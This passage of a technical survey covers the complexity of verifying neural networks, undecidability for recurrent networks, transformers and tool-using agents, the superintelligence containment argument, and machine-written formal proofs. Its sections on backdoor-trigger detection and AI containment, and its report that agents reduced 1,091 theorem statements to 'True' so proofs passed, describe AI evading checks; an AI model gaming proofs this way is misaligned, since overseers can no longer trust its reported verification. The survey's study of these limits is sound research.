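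Detecting triggers is Σ₂-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it by calling a robustness verifier, even if each call takes only one step, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This holds when the patch can be any size. For a patch of nine black or white pixels, 512 robustness queries are enough, one for each setting of the pixels. With 256 grey levels per pixel, the same patch has about 5 × 10^21 settings.

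An alternation of quantifiers does not always make a problem this hard. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies whether a given list of numbers can supply the weights and biases of a network that meets a target. If the network has to agree with a Boolean circuit on every input of 0s and 1s, the problem is Σ₂-complete, even with four neurons. If it has to agree with a given ReLU network on every real input, the quantifiers alternate in the same way, but for any fixed number of neurons the problem reduces to one NP condition and one coNP condition. This is because a polynomial number of test inputs can distinguish all the candidate networks that compute different functions.

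### Uncertain weights

Sontag's theorem applies to these properties because the weights are known constants. If the weights can vary, a neuron may multiply an unknown weight by an unknown value, and the formula is no longer linear. Weights have to be treated as variable when verification must allow for faulty memory, or for analog chips that store each weight only approximately.

Wurm asks whether some choice of weights within given ranges, together with some allowed input, produces an unsafe output. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no ReLUs, which can be verified with one linear program when the weights are known. Suppose the input is 1 and two weights, p and q, each lie between 1/2 and 2. One neuron multiplies the input by p, a second multiplies that result by q, and a third multiplies the input by q, so their values are p, pq and q. If an output is unsafe when pq = 1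 and p = 2q, the only unsafe weights are p = √2 and q = 1/√2, which are irrational. Larger networks of this kind can express systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and ab = 1, and deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete.

The problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even if the permitted error in each weight shrinks like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. However, the proof uses some weights in two places, as q is used here. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, also share weights. The complexity is open for networks that use each weight only once.

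In Soltanalian's noisy networks, the verifier knows the weights, so its query is still an ordinary reachability query. When the weights are uncertain, the verifier has to consider every possible weight value, and a mixed-integer program cannot directly express the products of weights and neuron values. Wurm notes that no other polynomial-size encoding as a mixed-integer program can exist unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

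Training also involves a search over weights. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), training ReLU networks is ∃ℝ-complete. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training sigmoid networks is decidable if and only if the existential theory of the reals with the exponential function is decidable, which is an open question. With sine as the activation function, training is undecidable.

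### Counting unsafe inputs

A user may want to know how many inputs violate a specification, since a network that fails on only one input in a billion may be acceptable. *#P* is the class of problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem. These problems can be very hard. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a #P solver could decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

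*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives a proof that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The proof follows the flawed first reduction by Katz and colleagues, but the one-layer reduction can be used instead because its unsafe inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments. For example, the network for the four-variable formula has exactly ten unsafe inputs, one for each satisfying assignment. Counting unsafe inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, which is #P-complete.

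With real-valued inputs, the number of violations is usually zero or infinite, so a count is useful only if the inputs come from a finite set. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have turned to approximate counts with probabilistic guarantees, which take much less time than exact counts.

### Complexity of the variants

The network uses ReLU and exact arithmetic unless the table states otherwise.

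| Variant | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability query | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| Many common non-linear activations | ∃ℝ-hard | *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU | Decidable exactly if real arithmetic with the exponential function is; open | Isac and colleagues |
| Smooth activations with a tolerance | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
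| Quantized network, linear or bit-vector specification | NP-complete | Alsmann and colleagues |
| Fixed-point width stated separately in binary, bit-vector specification | PSPACE-complete | Henzinger and colleagues (hardness), Alsmann and colleagues (membership) |
| The same with general floating-point numbers | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | Henzinger and colleagues (hardness), Alsmann and colleagues (membership) |
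| Equivalence of two networks | coNP-complete | Wurm |
| Monotonicity | coNP-complete | Wurm |
| Backdoor trigger with finitely many pixel values | Σ₂-complete | Wurm |
| Backdoor trigger with real pixel values | In Σ₂; hardness open | Wurm |
| Uncertain weights, some of them shared | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm |
| Number of violating inputs | #P-complete | *The #DNN-Verification Problem* |

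## When does undecidability return?

In every variant so far, an input of fixed size passes through the network once. If a network runs repeatedly on its own output, or if its input can be of any size, nothing limits the length of the computation in advance. Many questions that are decidable for feedforward networks then become undecidable, provided that the network computes with exact numbers, which can hold unlimited information. Decidability therefore depends on whether the computation and its memory have a limit, for networks and programs alike.

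### Storing a tape in one number

A Turing machine has a finite list of rules and a tape divided into cells. At each step, it reads the symbol under its head and, depending on that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes state. The tape has no maximum length, but a network has a fixed number of neurons. In 1991, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network can still simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape in the digits of a number.

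The version that Bournez and colleagues use works in base 4, with digit 1 for the symbol 0 and digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 has the digits 3, 1, 3, so its code is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

If every later cell holds 0, every later digit is 1 and the code is exactly 83/96, so an infinite tape can have a short code.

The simulation needs two operations on codes:

- To remove the first digit d, compute 4x − d. This turns 55/64 into 7/16, the code of 0, 1.
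- To put a digit d in front, compute (x + d)/4. With d = 1, this turns 7/16 into 23/64, the code of 0, 0, 1.

No valid code lies strictly between 1/2 and 3/4, so a ReLU network can find the first digit, as the narrow networks that encode 3-SAT do.

One number, x1, holds the tape to the left of the head, starting from the nearest cell. Another, x2, holds the cell under the head and everything to its right. Suppose that x1 is 1/4 (a single 0) and x2 is 55/64, and that the current rule is to replace a 1 with a 0 and move right. The network then computes

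```
x1:   1/4  →  (1/4 + 1)/4   = 5/16
x2:  55/64 →  4 · 55/64 − 3 = 7/16
```

For a left move, the update takes a digit from x1 and puts it in front of x2. A few extra digits at the start of x2 record the machine's state. Each combination of state and symbol has its own range of codes, and the update is affine on each range. Because there are gaps between the ranges, a continuous piecewise-linear function can join these affine pieces.

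Suppose an output is unsafe if its state digits encode the machine's final state. Then deciding whether the repeated network ever reaches an unsafe output is the halting problem, even if only one input is allowed. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine from a description on its tape, so there is one fixed ReLU network for which no algorithm can decide, given a starting point, whether repeatedly applying the network ever produces an unsafe output.

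### Why the notation of the bound matters

A limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable again, but its complexity depends on how the instance expresses that limit. Bournez and colleagues prove three results for repeated networks of width 4:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of reachability |
|---|---|
| In unary (a row of marks, one per step) | NP-complete |
| In binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
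| None | Undecidable |

Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the instance. A step limit of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. With a unary limit, a verifier can write out one copy of the network per step, as in bounded model checking, producing an ordinary feedforward network about as long as the instance. With a binary limit, 64 digits can encode more than 10^19 steps, so the written-out network can be exponentially longer than the instance. The certificate can also be exponentially longer, because a long run may use exponentially many digits of the starting point.

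No NEXPTIME-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. This result does not depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. It follows from the time hierarchy theorems, which show that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time.

Making the network narrower helps only at width 1. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, reachability for repeated networks of that width takes polynomial time if the limit is written in unary.

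### What the fourth coordinate does

As in the feedforward networks of width 4, the fourth coordinate flags invalid codes. The network needs this coordinate when the allowed inputs form a box, because almost no point in a box is a valid code. For example, 1/8 is invalid because its base-4 digits are 0 and 2. The simulation has no meaningful rule for such a number, so the network might reach the unsafe set even though the machine never halts.

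Before each step, the network therefore checks the leading digits. With z = 4x, it computes

err(z) = ReLU(1 − z) + ReLU(1/2 − ReLU(z − 5/2) − ReLU(5/2 − z))

For z between 0 and 4, this is 0 exactly when z lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, that is, when the leading digit is 1 or 3. For x = 1/8, z is 1/2 and the error is 1/2. The fourth coordinate takes the larger of its old value and the new error, so it is at least 1/2 from then on. The run therefore never reaches the unsafe set, where the fourth coordinate must be 0.

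The network checks one digit per step because a single pass through a finite ReLU network cannot separate the valid codes from all of the infinitely many gaps between them. Invalid digits that the head never reaches do not affect the result.

The undecidability result doesn't depend on this check, because its single starting point is a valid code, which makes every later point valid too. Width 3 is therefore enough.

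### Exact numbers and real hardware

Removing a digit multiplies the number by 4, and any rounding error grows by the same factor. Over 20 such steps, an error of 10^−12 grows to about 1. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so it can store a tape of about 26 cells.

A repeated network on real hardware stores its state in finitely many bits, so it has finitely many states. If the state consists of four 64-bit numbers, there are at most 2^256 states, or about 10^77, and a run that has not reached the unsafe set after that many steps never will. Reachability is therefore decidable, and it is in PSPACE because an algorithm needs to store only the current state and a step counter. It is also PSPACE-hard when the number of coordinates can grow, because the network can then store one cell of a Turing machine's tape in each coordinate.

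An ordinary program on a computer with a fixed amount of memory also has finitely many states, so undecidability applies to idealised versions of both programs and networks. The idealisation is still informative, because no computer could go through 10^77 states one by one.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A network that controls a machine repeatedly receives the current state and chooses an action, which affects the next state. If a piecewise-linear function describes the physics, the controller and the physics together form one ReLU network, and k control steps are k copies of that network connected in sequence.

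The properties that Katz and colleagues proved for the collision-avoidance networks concern the output for a single decision, such as the score for "do nothing" in a given encounter. Whether two aircraft ever collide depends on a series of decisions. If the system decided once per second, a 100-second encounter would involve 100 passes through networks with 300 ReLUs each, or 30,000 ReLUs in total. A formula for the whole encounter would also need the sines and cosines that describe a turning aircraft, which are not piecewise linear.

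If the system has to remain safe forever, no number of copies is enough. Pascal Koiran, Michel Cosnard and Max Garzon showed in 1994 that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear function of two variables can simulate any Turing machine, so whether a system stays safe is undecidable even when its state has just two variables. As with programs, a search can confirm that a system is unsafe, but it never ends if the system is safe.

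Good controllers are often stable, meaning that they bring nearby states together, whereas the simulation pushes them apart by a factor of 4 for each digit it removes. Suppose that each step at least halves the distance between any two states. All runs then approach a single resting point. If every run starts within distance 1 of that point, and no unsafe state is within 0.001 of it, then after 10 steps every run is too close to the point to be unsafe. A verifier can therefore prove safety for all time by checking only the first 10 steps. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that undecidability also disappears for networks that merely never increase distances.

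### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, combining each item with its hidden state, a list of numbers from the previous step. Each run ends when the sequence does, but sequences can be arbitrarily long. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent ReLU network with rational weights, whether the network gives some sequence of letters a score of at least 1/2.

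The proof is a reduction from a problem that Emil Post published in 1946. Each letter comes with an upper and a lower string of 0s and 1s. The question is whether some sequence of letters gives the same result when we join its upper strings as when we join its lower strings. Here is an example:

| Letter | Upper string | Lower string |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 101 |
| b | 11 | 1 |

The sequence ab gives 1011 both times. No algorithm can answer this question for every such list, because the length of the shortest matching sequence has no computable limit.

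The network stores the upper string as a number p and the lower string as a number q, both starting at 0. Adding a bit u to either string changes its number from x to (x + u)/2.

| Sequence so far | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| ab | 13/16 | 13/16 |

If every string starts with a 1, two different strings never have the same number. (Otherwise 1 and 01 would both give 1/2.)

The network must then produce a score that reaches a threshold exactly when p = q. Let r = (p + 1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when p = q. The product r(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/4, reached only at r = 1/2. A network with fixed weights cannot multiply p by itself, but it can keep p², pq and q² in its hidden state. For example, the new value of p² is (p² + 2up + u²)/4, which is linear in the old values.

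The update also has to depend on the letter. Bollig gives the hidden state a separate group of neurons for each letter and subtracts 1 from the sums in every group except the current letter's. The sums lie between 0 and 1 before the subtraction, so ReLU sets the other groups to 0.

This proof also relies on exact numbers, since p and q gain digits with every letter. If the hidden neurons instead use a step function that outputs only 0 or 1, a network with n hidden neurons has at most 2^n hidden states, so it is a finite automaton and the question is decidable.

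### Graphs of any size

A graph network assigns a list of numbers to each node of a graph, such as a molecule or a social network. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. A graph classifier then adds up the results for all nodes and computes one output for the whole graph. The number of layers is fixed, and the computation has no loops.

Sälzer and Lange show in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) that reachability is undecidable for graph classifiers if the graph can be any size. They define *graph linear programming*, which extends linear programs to graphs whose nodes carry lists of numbers, and prove it undecidable by a reduction from Post's correspondence problem. A graph can hold a record of any length, with one piece at each node. The network only needs to check each piece against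 its neighbours and add up the errors, because the total is 0 exactly when every check succeeds.

The undecidability result depends on adding up all the nodes. Sälzer and Lange also prove that verification is decidable for networks that classify a single node, if each node has a limited number of neighbours. After three layers, a node's output depends only on nodes within three edges of it. If no node has more than four neighbours, there are at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 36 = 53 such nodes. A verifier can try every way of connecting them and solve an ordinary reachability query for each.

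### Transformers on inputs of any length

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, but the amount of computation grows with the length of the sequence.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer accepts at least one input, of any length. This problem is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, because attention can then distinguish only a limited amount of information in a long sequence. The paper proves that the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard in some of these cases.

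*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025), by Pascal Bergsträßer, Ryan Cotterell and Anthony Lin, shows that verifying transformers with hard attention is EXPSPACE-complete. In hard attention, each position takes information only from the position with the highest score. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It contains NEXPTIME, so this intractability result also depends on no unproven assumption.

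Hard attention keeps the problem decidable because it limits the number of values that can occur. With one attention mechanism per layer, a position's new value depends only on its own old value and that of one other position. If the alphabet has 10 letters and the transformer does not number the positions, at most 100 values can occur after the first layer and 10,000 after the second, however long the sequence is. Averaging over the whole sequence would remove this limit.

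| System | Numbers | Size of the input or run | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ReLU network | Exact | No limit on steps | Undecidable |
| Repeated ReLU network | Fixed number of bits | No limit on steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Exact | Sequences of any length | Undecidable |
| Graph classifier | Exact | Graphs of any size | Undecidable |
| Node classifier | Exact | Limited number of neighbours | Decidable |
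| Transformer, idealised | Exact | Sequences of any length | Undecidable |
| Transformer | Fixed number of bits | Sequences of any length | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard in some cases |
| Transformer with hard attention | Finitely many values | Sequences of any length | EXPSPACE-complete |

### Language models that write and use tools

A language model generates text by repeatedly computing one token from the text so far and adding it to the end. Bollig defines the output of a transformer run this way as everything before a special end token. If the end token never comes, the output is undefined, as it is for a program that never halts. Without limits on precision and length, transformers that generate text this way can simulate any Turing machine.

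A deployed model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that it can take into account. If each new token depends only on that window, the model's behavior is determined by finitely many possible token sequences, about 10^5,000,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million. Whether the model can ever produce a given phrase is therefore decidable in principle, but no computer could decide it by checking every sequence.

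External memory removes even this limit. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, can simulate a universal Turing machine if a simple program lets it read and write an external memory. The model's weights stay the same, and the memory acts as the tape. The universal machine has 15 states and 2 symbols, so the model has to respond correctly to only 30 combinations of state and symbol. Schuurmans and two colleagues later obtained a similar result using the model's own growing output as the memory.

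Tools also make verification undecidable. Suppose an agent (a language model that can act through software) can run code and delete files, and reliably follows the instruction to run a program P and delete a certain file once P finishes. The agent deletes the file if and only if P halts, so no verifier can decide, for every instruction, whether the agent will ever delete the file. This argument doesn't depend on how the language model works, so it would hold even if we had a complete proof about what the model does in a single pass.

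The argument assumes that P can use unlimited time and memory. If the system stops P after an hour, a verifier can answer the question by running P for an hour. Limiting the number of model calls and tool calls also makes the agent a bounded computation. But the verifier still has to consider everything the tools might return, such as the contents of any web page the agent might open.

### The containment argument

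In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues apply undecidability to advanced AI. They assume that a superintelligent system can run any program. They argue that containing it would require an algorithm that decides whether running a given program on given data would harm humans. They prove that no such algorithm exists by adapting the "assert false" reduction from the halting problem. In their version, the program harms humans once the machine it simulates has halted.

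The proof is correct, but it rules out only an algorithm that always gives the right answer in advance for every program, and containment may not need one. A guard that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless would also block some harmless ones, but it would never let a harmful one through. Another guard could check each action just before it takes effect, without predicting whether the program will ever reach it. Both guards need a precise definition of harm, which the theorem assumes and which may be the harder problem in practice.

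In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Gabriel Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system meets a non-trivial requirement on its behaviour. But they argue that developers can instead build a system from operations already proved to meet the requirement, combined so that the whole system meets it too. They also propose designing the system to guarantee that it always halts.

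The first part of the reply is sound, since undecidability over all programs doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one. The halting requirement achieves less than the title suggests. Running a program that always halts shows what it does on one input, but no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether some input leads to an unsafe output. To rule out unsafe outputs on all inputs, developers need more than a guarantee of halting, such as a fixed limit on the computation or a proof that comes with the design. The reply also doesn't show that anyone can build a highly capable system this way. Current language models get their abilities from training, and their developers don't assemble them from operations with proven properties.

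## How does software verification succeed despite Rice's theorem, and what carries over to networks?

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that gives a correct answer for every program, but an engineer only has to verify the program at hand. Bounded model checking covers every run up to a fixed length. To cover runs of any length, a verifier can report "unknown" on programs it cannot handle, rely on a person to supply the proof steps it cannot find, accept only programs in a restricted language, or check a large program one component at a time. The large projects that succeeded combined several of these methods. Interval bounds and solvers also work on neural networks, but methods that depend on someone knowing why the code is correct are much harder to transfer.

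### Invariants

This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
assume n ≥ 0          (n a whole number)
s ← 0
i ← 0
while i < n:
    i ← i + 1
    s ← s + i
assert 2·s = n·(n + 1)
```

No fixed number of passes covers every n, but a proof can use this invariant:

2·s = i·(i + 1) and i ≤ n

It takes three steps:

1. The invariant holds before the loop, because s and i are both 0 and n is at least 0.
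2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose it holds and i < n. The pass changes i to i + 1 and s to s + i + 1. Twice the new s is i·(i + 1) + 2·(i + 1) = (i + 1)·(i + 2), as the invariant requires for the new i. Since i was below n, the new i is at most n.
3. The invariant implies the assertion when the loop ends. The loop ends only when i ≥ n, and the invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n and 2·s = n·(n + 1).

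None of these steps contains a loop, so a solver can check each one as a single formula. Together they cover infinitely many runs, because step 2 does not depend on how many passes came before.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. A statement can be true after every pass and still fail step 2. For example, s is never negative in this program, but s ≥ 0 also allows s = 0 and i = −5, from which the next pass would make s = −4. Adding i ≥ 0 fixes this. No algorithm can find a checkable invariant for every safe program. If one could, running it alongside a search for false assertions would decide whether any program is safe. But the person who wrote a loop usually knows why it works and can write down the invariant.

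### Contracts and restricted languages

A *contract* specifies what a function requires of its input and what it guarantees about its result. If the summing program is written as a function sum(n), its contract requires n ≥ 0 and guarantees that the result r satisfies 2·r = n·(n + 1). A verifier checks the loop against this contract once. When another program calls sum(n), the verifier uses the contract in its proof without analyzing the loop again.

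Contracts keep large proofs manageable by letting a verifier check each function separately. Suppose a program calls ten functions in a row and each has 10 possible paths. The program has 10^10 paths, but with contracts the verifier needs to check only 100 and give a short proof that each function's contract guarantees what the next function requires.

Restricting the language can make proofs fully automatic. For example, the Linux kernel lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into it only after a built-in verifier has accepted them. Until 2019 these programs could not contain loops. This approach relies on the verifier being correct, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers found a previously unknown bug in the eBPF verifier.

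### Abstract interpretation

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, finds invariants automatically by considering only invariants of a simple form. With intervals, the invariant gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. Consider this program:

```
i ← 0
j ← 100
while i < 100:
    i ← i + 1
    j ← j − 1
assert j ≥ 0
```

The analysis keeps a range for each variable that covers all the passes so far:

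| Stage | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 100 |
| After at most one pass | 0 to 1 | 99 to 100 |
| After at most two passes | 0 to 2 | 98 to 100 |
| Widening | 0 or more | 100 or less |
| One more pass | 0 to 100 | 100 or less |
| After the loop | 100 | 100 or less |

Repeating these passes would never finish, because the lower bound on j would keep falling even after the upper bound on i had settled at 100. The analyser therefore drops every bound that is still changing, a step called *widening*. One more pass recovers the upper bound on i, since the loop body runs only when i is at most 99.

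The analyser finds the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 and j ≤ 100 automatically. But this invariant does not imply j ≥ 0, so the analyser reports a possible violation. This is a false alarm, because j always ends at 0. Separate intervals cannot express that i and j always add up to 100. An analyser that uses a method called octagons also tracks sums and differences of pairs of variables, so it finds i + j = 100 and proves the assertion.

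An analyser's *abstract domain* is the kind of invariant it considers. Richer domains cause fewer false alarms but take more time. By Rice's theorem, a sound analyser that always finishes must raise false alarms on some programs. For any finite collection of programs, though, some domain causes no false alarms.

### Astrée and flight-control software

Astrée, an abstract interpreter developed at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, checks C programs for runtime errors, such as division by zero or an array index out of range. According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée reports every possible error and occasionally some that cannot happen. It proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no runtime errors, and it raised no false alarms. That software had 130,000 lines in its first version and 250,000 in its second (Cousot, 2007). Cousot, Cousot and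 colleagues report that proofs of this kind took a few hours of computation.

The number of false alarms determines whether such a tool is useful. On a program of a few hundred thousand lines, a false-alarm rate of 5% would leave several person-years of manual work.

Astrée's developers achieved their result by specialising. Engineers had specified the flight-control software as blocks that run in step with a clock, and a generator had turned these specifications into C. Generated code repeats a small number of patterns many times, so a domain designed for one pattern, such as a digital filter, can remove many false alarms at once. Astrée also had to prove only the absence of runtime errors, a modest property that does not guarantee the software steers the aircraft correctly.

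### seL4

The seL4 project proved a much stronger property with far more human work. seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls access to memory and the processor. Its developers proved that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step.

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof did not cover the remaining C code, which starts up the machine, or 600 lines of assembly. Design, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years.

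The proof depended on layers that people had designed. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proof connects the abstract specification to an executable one, and the executable one to the C code. The kernel and verification teams worked together from the start, so they could change the design where a proof would have been too difficult. The kernel's performance is still comparable to that of other fast kernels of the same family.

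### Proofs written by language models

Proofs on this scale were rare because people had to write them. Even in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier passes most of the work to an SMT solver, programmers often have to add loop invariants and other annotations. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (Dafny, 2025) describes a tool that adds them using a language model and a search. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that language models are particularly well suited to writing proofs, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

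Results from early 2026 were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result, by GPT-4, was 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) found that language models still struggled to write complete proofs, even with well-stated theorems and all the relevant libraries.

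Within months, researchers were using agents to verify whole systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that had not been designed with verification in mind. Verifying its 6,657 lines of C and assembly took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a DeepMind team and its agents verified the compiled code of the encryption library in the messaging app Signal. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions.

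| System | Who wrote the proofs | Main property | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | The C code follows an abstract specification | 200,000 |
| xv6 | Mostly agents, guided by two researchers | The kernel preserves its invariants, and certain commands print only what they should | 1.6 million |
| Signal's encryption library | Agents, guided by a team | The compiled code matches its specification | 6.5 million |
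| 123 open-source libraries | Claude | No crashes under stated conditions | About 180 million |

The line counts show that people no longer have to write every line of a proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that agent-written proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust code. The line counts don't measure difficulty, however. The xv6 proof, for example, works at the level of machine instructions and includes page tables, interrupts and power failures.

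People still had to decide what to prove and how to divide the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications for xv6, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. When people have already set the contracts, agents can write proofs as compact as human ones. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent used 27,993 lines to prove code against contracts, compared with the 33,502 lines people had written for the same contracts.

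A proof checker cannot detect when a theorem states the wrong property. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used agents to translate CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof assistant to another in about six weeks, compared with about three person-years for the original. Their first audit found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had reduced to "True". Such theorems are trivial to prove, and the translated files had compiled without errors. Similarly, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agent-written security software in which a wrongly ordered key derivation passed every proof obligation.

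Bug-finding experiments also suggest that intended behaviour is hard to infer from code. Help Net Security describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by attempting informal correctness proofs. It found all 21 when researchers supplied the rule the program should obey, but only 8 when it had to infer the rule from the source code. Part of the difference probably arises because the rule also shows where to look.

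### Interval bounds on networks

Interval bounds are easier to compute for a network than for a program. A network has no loops, so the analysis needs no widening and finishes after one pass through the layers. It loses precision for the same reason that it raised the false alarm about i and j. For the max network, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 on the unit square, interval analysis gave an upper bound of 2 instead of 1 because it treated the two terms as independent.

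A verifier can improve the bound by dividing the square into smaller boxes of side h. In the corner box next to (1, 1), x1 − x2 is at most h and x2 is at most 1, so the bound is 1 + h. No other box has a higher bound.

| Boxes | Side | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

With 100 boxes, interval analysis can prove that y never exceeds 1.1, but no number of boxes is enough to prove that it never exceeds 1. With 784 inputs, halving each side of the input box once would produce 2^784 boxes. Splitting on the state of a ReLU works better here, since two cases are enough for an exact answer.

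Solvers also carry over to networks, and the verifiers built by Ehlers and by Katz and colleagues both use them. For networks, Isac and colleagues also adopted Isabelle's practice of having a separate program check each proof.

### Networks designed for interval bounds

A network can compute nearly the same function in a way that suits intervals. For each k from 0 to 9, let

```
a_k = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(10·x1 − k))
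b_k = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(10·x2 − k))
c_k = 1 − ReLU(1 − a_k − b_k)
```

and let y be the sum of the ten values c_k, divided by 10. Here a_k rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from k/10 to (k + 1)/10, and b_k does the same for x2. Each c_k is a_k + b_k, capped at 1. On (0.9, 0.4), the values c_0 to c_8 are 1 and c_9 is 0, so y = 0.9. The output equals the larger input unless both inputs lie in the same tenth, in which case it is too high by at most 0.05.

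Interval analysis now proves the specification on the whole unit square at once. It bounds every a_k, b_k and c_k between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 1. However, this network uses 50 ReLUs instead of 3, and its output has a small error.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function f on a bounded region and every tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within δ of the smallest and largest values of f on that box. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the result to most other activation functions in use. So if a classification task has a robust solution, some network solves it and can be proved robust with interval bounds.

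The theorem does not give a practical way to build the network, because its construction places a grid over the inputs and adds neurons for each cell. If each input ranges from 0 to 1 and the grid spacing is 0.1, two inputs give 100 cells and 784 inputs give 10^784.

Wang and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can turn every network into one with accurate interval bounds. If such a method existed, one pass of interval arithmetic on the converted network would estimate the range of the original network's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, estimating this range with error below 1/2 is NP-hard, as shown earlier using the clique network with one extra ReLU. Constructing a provably robust network is therefore hard even when starting from a robust one.

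### Limits of interval certification

Interval bounds also have limits that do not depend on computing time. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove one in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. In their setting, points are spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and the sign of the network's output gives the label. With as few as three points, no ReLU network lets interval bounds prove the correct label on every range of inputs that stays less than 1 away from one of the points.

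This does not contradict the approximation theorem, which allows an error of δ. The output must pass through 0 between two points with different labels, so ranges that end near the crossing allow almost no error. If the proof only has to cover inputs within a fixed distance less than 1, the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists.

That network may need more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues show that for a distance of 1/2, no network with one hidden layer allows intervals to prove the labels of nine or more alternating points, although such networks can classify them robustly. The reason is that the ReLUs in one layer have to cancel each other. For example, the zigzag function

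ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 4) − 2·ReLU(x − 6) + 2·ReLU(x − 8)

has slope 1 to the right of x = 8, because 1 − 2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 1. Interval arithmetic cannot cancel these terms. It adds the sizes of the slopes, which gives 9, so an input range of width 1 produces an output range of width 9 instead of 1.

### Training a network to be verifiable

For networks trained in the ordinary way, to reduce the error on example images, verifiers based on such bounds can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. *Certified training* aims to raise this percentage. The version that uses intervals computes bounds on the outputs for a whole box around each image, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow. The network therefore learns weights for which the bounds are tight.

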